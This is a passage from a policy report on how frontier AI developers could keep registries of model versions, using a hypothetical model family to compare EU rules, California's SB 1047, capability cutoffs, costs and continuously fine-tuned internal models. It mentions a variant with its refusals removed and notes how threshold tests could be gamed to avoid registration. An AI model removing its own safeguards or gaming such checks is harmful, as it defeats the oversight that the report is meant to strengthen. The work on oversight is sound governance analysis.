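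Neither system is meant to decide which of a frontier developer's models need a safety assessment. One of *Gypscie*'s conditions for a new model, for example, is a change in the problem it solves, such as a switch from predicting a number to sorting items into categories. Every member of the Alder family predicts the next token, so the developer needs a different rule. A reasonable one, based on the triggers in company policies and laws, would put an item on the short list if it meets any of these conditions:

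- it completes a pre-training run or adds at least 10²⁵ FLOP;
- a short set of tests shows a material difference from its last fully assessed ancestor;
- somebody has deliberately weakened its safeguards;
- employees use it widely, or it has access to sensitive systems.

The table uses this rule for the full log and the added-compute version of the cutoff.

| Item | Released names | Pre-training runs | 10²⁵ FLOP added | Full log with short list |
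|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No entry | Entry | Entry | Distinct model |
| 1,999 earlier checkpoints | No entry | Part of the base model's entry | No entry | In the log only |
| Alder | Entry | Part of the base model's entry | Entry | Distinct model |
| Variant without refusals | No entry | Part of the base model's entry | No entry | Distinct model |
| Alder Mini | Entry | Entry | Entry | Distinct model |
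| Merge | No entry | Part of the base model's entry | No entry | Distinct model |
| 40 adapters | No entry | Part of the base model's entry | No entry | One distinct model, 39 versions |
| Quantised copy | Shares Alder's entry | Part of the base model's entry | No entry | Version of Alder |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **3** | **2,045 records, 6 distinct models** |

The first three designs have no separate entry for the variant without refusals, the merge or the virology adapter, although a safety team would want to assess all three. The example includes such cases by design, so it can't show how common they are. It does show that all three can take very little compute to make and never have a public name.

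If the tests behind the short list didn't cover biology, the virology adapter would look like the other 39. The developer could still correct the mistake later, because the log would show which adapter it was, which customer used it and what else came from it.

### How European and Californian rules would class the family

The next table applies the EU's April 2025 draft, its July 2025 guidelines and California's vetoed SB 1047 to the same items. It assumes that the developer trains everything itself and that the base model cost more than $100 million.

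| Item | EU draft | EU final guidelines | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Distinct model | Model | Covered model |
| 1,999 earlier checkpoints | Versions | Same model | Unclear |
| Alder | Distinct model | Same model | Covered model |
| Variant without refusals | Version, but unclear for systemic-risk duties | Same model | Probably a derivative, but unclear |
| Alder Mini | Distinct model | Probably a new model, but unclear | Probably neither |
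| Merge | Version, but unclear for systemic-risk duties | Same model | Probably a derivative |
| 40 adapters | Versions, but the virology adapter is unclear for systemic-risk duties | Same model | Probably derivatives, but unclear |
| Quantised copy | Version | Same model | Derivative |

The unclear cases under the EU draft come from its wording on systemic risk. For the systemic-risk duties, the AI Office would have treated a provider's modification as a distinct model if it led to "a significant change in systemic risk". The draft presumed such a change if the modification used more than about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, but did not rule one out below that. Removing Alder's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute and could still have met the test.

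Under the final guidelines, Alder Mini's status depends on whether its training counts as a large pre-training run. The European Commission gives no minimum size for such a run, but 3×10²⁵ FLOP is three times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the training probably qualifies. However, distillation could also count as further development of Alder.

SB 1047 is hardest to apply to the smallest items, such as unfinished checkpoints. As passed by the California Legislature, the bill covered any model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations. Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters plus an architecture. Under that definition, 1,333 of the unfinished checkpoints would also be covered models, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

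If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, the variant without refusals would cost around $1,000, far below the $10 million minimum in the bill's clause on small fine-tunes. The cost condition seems to have been a late addition. In the June 2024 version, compute alone determined when a fine-tune became a covered model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also takes the bill to mean that fine-tunes below 3×10²⁵ operations remain derivatives. Adapters pose a further problem because the bill defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights", and an adapter doesn't change the original weights.

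No column clearly counts the variant without refusals as a distinct model. SB 1047 was the best for safety, because it required developers to guard against serious harm from derivatives as well as from covered models. A developer could therefore comply with any of these texts and still need a more detailed registry for its own safety work.

### Cutoffs based on ability

A developer might try to record only the files that matter instead of every file. It would then need a rule that picks out those files, works even when a large change happens in small steps, and doesn't require more testing than it saves.

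**A minimum level of ability.** Suppose the developer records only models that reach a set level on tests of biology, hacking and other dangerous skills. This would exclude the early checkpoints. The rule would still work if a model improved in small steps, because the model would be recorded once it reached that level.

The main difficulty is that the developer has to test each file before it knows whether to record it. If each test took two hours, one server would need 170 days to test all 2,045 files, whereas software could log them all in seconds. The developer could test only every hundredth checkpoint, but it would then need some record of the others to know which it had skipped.

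Scores near the line are also unreliable. Suppose the line is 50 per cent on a 500-question test, and a checkpoint would score 52 per cent if the test were infinitely long. With a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, it would score below 50 per cent about 19 per cent of the time. A team that wanted to avoid a registry entry could test it five times on new questions and keep the lowest score, which would fall below the line 64 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many tests to run, and record any item whose score is within the margin of error of the line.

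A minimum level also removes weak models from the lineage record, even though a weak model may have written or selected training data for a strong one. Once the base model is above the level, nearly all of its derivatives will be too, so the rule no longer distinguishes between them.

**A minimum change from the parent.** McKernon and colleagues would require a full new entry when a version exceeds the most capable one in its family by, for example, 20 per cent in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous capability. Alder's compute is 40 per cent higher than the base model's, so Alder would need its own full entry if the base model were already in the registry.

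Read literally, the rule compares each version with the previous best, even if that version added only a name. Four successive increases of 19 per cent would then double the training compute without a single full entry:

1.19⁴ ≈ 2.01

If the developer instead compared each version with the last one that had a full entry, the second step would trigger the rule, because 1.19² is about 1.42. McKernon and colleagues limit the problem by requiring a new family for any version deployed more than two years after the first registration, but two years is a long time for a frontier model.

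Percentage increases also work badly for test scores. If the best version scores 84 per cent, no later version can beat it by a fifth, because that would take a score of 100.8 per cent. The proposal's alternative is a fixed score, such as 80 per cent on a test of whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. A fixed score avoids the ceiling but triggers only once.

The developer knows a model's size and compute in advance, but a registry based on those figures would miss the virology adapter, which took less than a millionth of Alder's compute. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge have seen similar cases, in which organisations fine-tuned open models on fairly small datasets and quickly changed what the models could do, using far less than a third of the original compute. Testing for changes in ability would find the adapter, but not the variant without refusals, which has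 the same abilities as Alder.

Some triggers don't depend on a model's ability. Before running any tests, a developer can know who uses the model, what it can access and whether somebody has removed its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by their tasks, which include AI research, writing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model counts even if the public can use it too. SB 1047 had a broader trigger, requiring an assessment before the developer used a covered model or derivative for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

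SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither law defines the word, so it could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results.

In the Alder family, these triggers pick out the merge, because employees use it to write code, and the variant without refusals, because its safeguards are gone. They miss the virology adapter and any accidental damage to safeguards, which small fine-tunes sometimes cause and only tests reveal.

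Wide use can grow in small steps too. If the trigger were 100 employees and a company gave each of 40 teams of 25 its own adapter, a thousand people would be using nearly the same model without any adapter reaching the trigger. The registry can prevent this by counting the users of all models with the same parent together. Access is easier to control because the company's systems can refuse to connect any model whose hash isn't in the registry.

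Together, short tests and the triggers for use, access and safeguards cover all the difficult items in the example. They work better as conditions for putting an item on the short list than for logging it, because a developer can later add an overlooked item to the short list only if it was logged.

### What detailed records cost

**Staff time.** If employees spent ten minutes on each of the 2,045 files, the work would take about 340 hours, or more than two months for one person. Automatic logging removes nearly all of this. Employees still have to add details that software can't supply, such as why a model exists and who may use it, but only for the 46 files that aren't intermediate checkpoints, which takes about eight hours. The developer can delete old weights and keep their records, but it can't later test a deleted model.

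Assessing a model takes much more work than recording it. If one full assessment took a team two weeks, the team would need 12 weeks for the six distinct models on the short list and 53 years for the 1,378 entries under the total-compute cutoff. A registry that requires a full assessment of every entry therefore has to be coarse.

The developer can also reuse some of the earlier evaluation. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the tasks, scoring methods and evidence about unchanged parts of the process often remain valid after an update, but that claims about a model's answers need new evidence if the model has changed materially. The paper would base the amount of retesting on what is at stake and how much the developer knows about the change. For the quantised copy, whose only change is rounding, a short comparison with Alder may be enough.

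One model's results can sometimes help to assess another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires developers to specify which tested versions were identical to the released model and which had reduced safeguards. If none was identical, they must estimate the difference in capability. The developer could therefore test the variant without refusals for dangerous knowledge and use the results in Alder's assessment, as long as the registry records how the two are related.

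For internal models, Charnock and colleagues propose reporting benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that complex agent benchmarks are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing infrastructure, but they expect the burden to be manageable because developers already run these tests for public releases. A company with dozens of internal variants would still have to choose which ones to include.

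A complete log would be useful to competitors, and thieves could use it to find which file has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of model families could reveal a new pre-training run well before release, and they suggest giving such details to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. Hadfield and colleagues would likewise have developers report to governments in confidence, without handing over weights or training data.

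Most employees at the company need only the short list, and the locations of the files can stay with the few people who manage them. Secrecy is a reason to restrict access to the log rather than to go without one. An intruder who can read the log may well be able to find the files anyway, and without the log the company would have more trouble working out what the intruder took.

Lawyers may also worry that a regulator or court could use detailed records against the company. Automatic logging makes it harder for employees to leave out an embarrassing model, which they might be tempted to do if they had to create each entry by hand.

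### Models that change continuously

All four designs assume that a developer finishes a model before using it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models may not develop this way. A public product needs stable versions because customers depend on them, but a company can keep fine-tuning an internal model on its own code every day. It can also split one assessed model into several variants that keep changing separately.

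They give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and fine-tunes daily throughout February. By March it may be substantially different, although the company judged every change immaterial. If each day's training raised a score by half a per cent, the total after 60 days would be:

1.005⁶⁰ ≈ 1.35

That is a 35 per cent increase. A registry of released names would contain nothing about this model, and a registry of pre-training runs would show no change. California and New York require a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that regulators receive only the summary, not the test results behind it.

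A developer could partly solve the problem by creating a version every week: freezing a copy of the weights, logging it, running the short tests and comparing the results with those of the last fully assessed copy. With a 10 per cent limit on the difference, the example would need a new assessment in the third week.

Whenever a model splits into separate variants, the log would start a new branch and record when their shared ancestor was last assessed. The developer could then see which branches had gone longest without an assessment. The developer should also record when each copy was in use, or it won't be able to connect an incident to the weights that caused it.

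Weekly copies don't help if the model becomes dangerous on a Tuesday and the next test is on Friday. For a model with access to sensitive systems, the developer may have to test each update before using it, which would mean giving up truly continuous training. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* similarly argues that frequent updates don't make old evidence apply to a new model, even if they make a proposed use impractical.

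Some internal systems also don't correspond to a single weight file. Kwon and Casper describe models that call other models, edit the code those models depend on and start training runs. For such a system, the registry has to list the system's own weights, its permissions and the models it can call.

### The case for a coarse registry

Coarse registries have advantages, especially for governments. A regulator with a small staff can read two entries about the Alder family but could do little with 2,045. McKernon and colleagues want a minimal register because too much reporting could slow development, overload the people who run the register and discourage companies from complying. They also expect reporting to be hardest for small companies.

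A coarse count is also easier to predict. Under the pre-training-run rule, a developer knows before training how many sets of documents it will need, whereas under a rule based on test results it may find out only a week before release. Companies have lobbied for the more predictable approach. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for providers to update the EU's documentation template only for "distinct models" and not for new versions. The final Code of Practice rightly kept the requirement to cover updated versions, because customers could otherwise be relying on a description of an older model.

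Coarse entries can encourage caution if a company must apply a family's strictest rule to every member. McKernon and colleagues propose this requirement because developers would otherwise put all their models into one family to reduce paperwork. If the virology adapter needed stronger security, every other model in its family would need it too, so the developer would have a reason to register the adapter separately. This incentive works only if the developer has tested the adapter.

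The experiments on small fine-tunes also support a somewhat coarse registry, because most harmless fine-tunes change little about a model's behavior outside their task. Separate entries for 39 of Alder's 40 adapters would probably add nothing to a regulator's understanding of risk.

These are strong arguments for a short public register and a short list of models that need full assessments, but much weaker ones against a detailed internal log, which takes little work to keep and which no outsider has to read. The developer can produce any of the coarse lists by grouping the log's records, but it can't reconstruct the log from a list of two names. It also needs the log to answer some questions about its public entries. *Silent Updates*, for example, gives credit only if an outsider can connect the model in a developer's API to a specific published safety evaluation. The developer can't publish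 that connection unless it has recorded which weights it tested and which it serves.

For a small company, the choice of design may hardly matter. If it has one base model and three fine-tunes, it can keep the full log in a spreadsheet and assess all four models.
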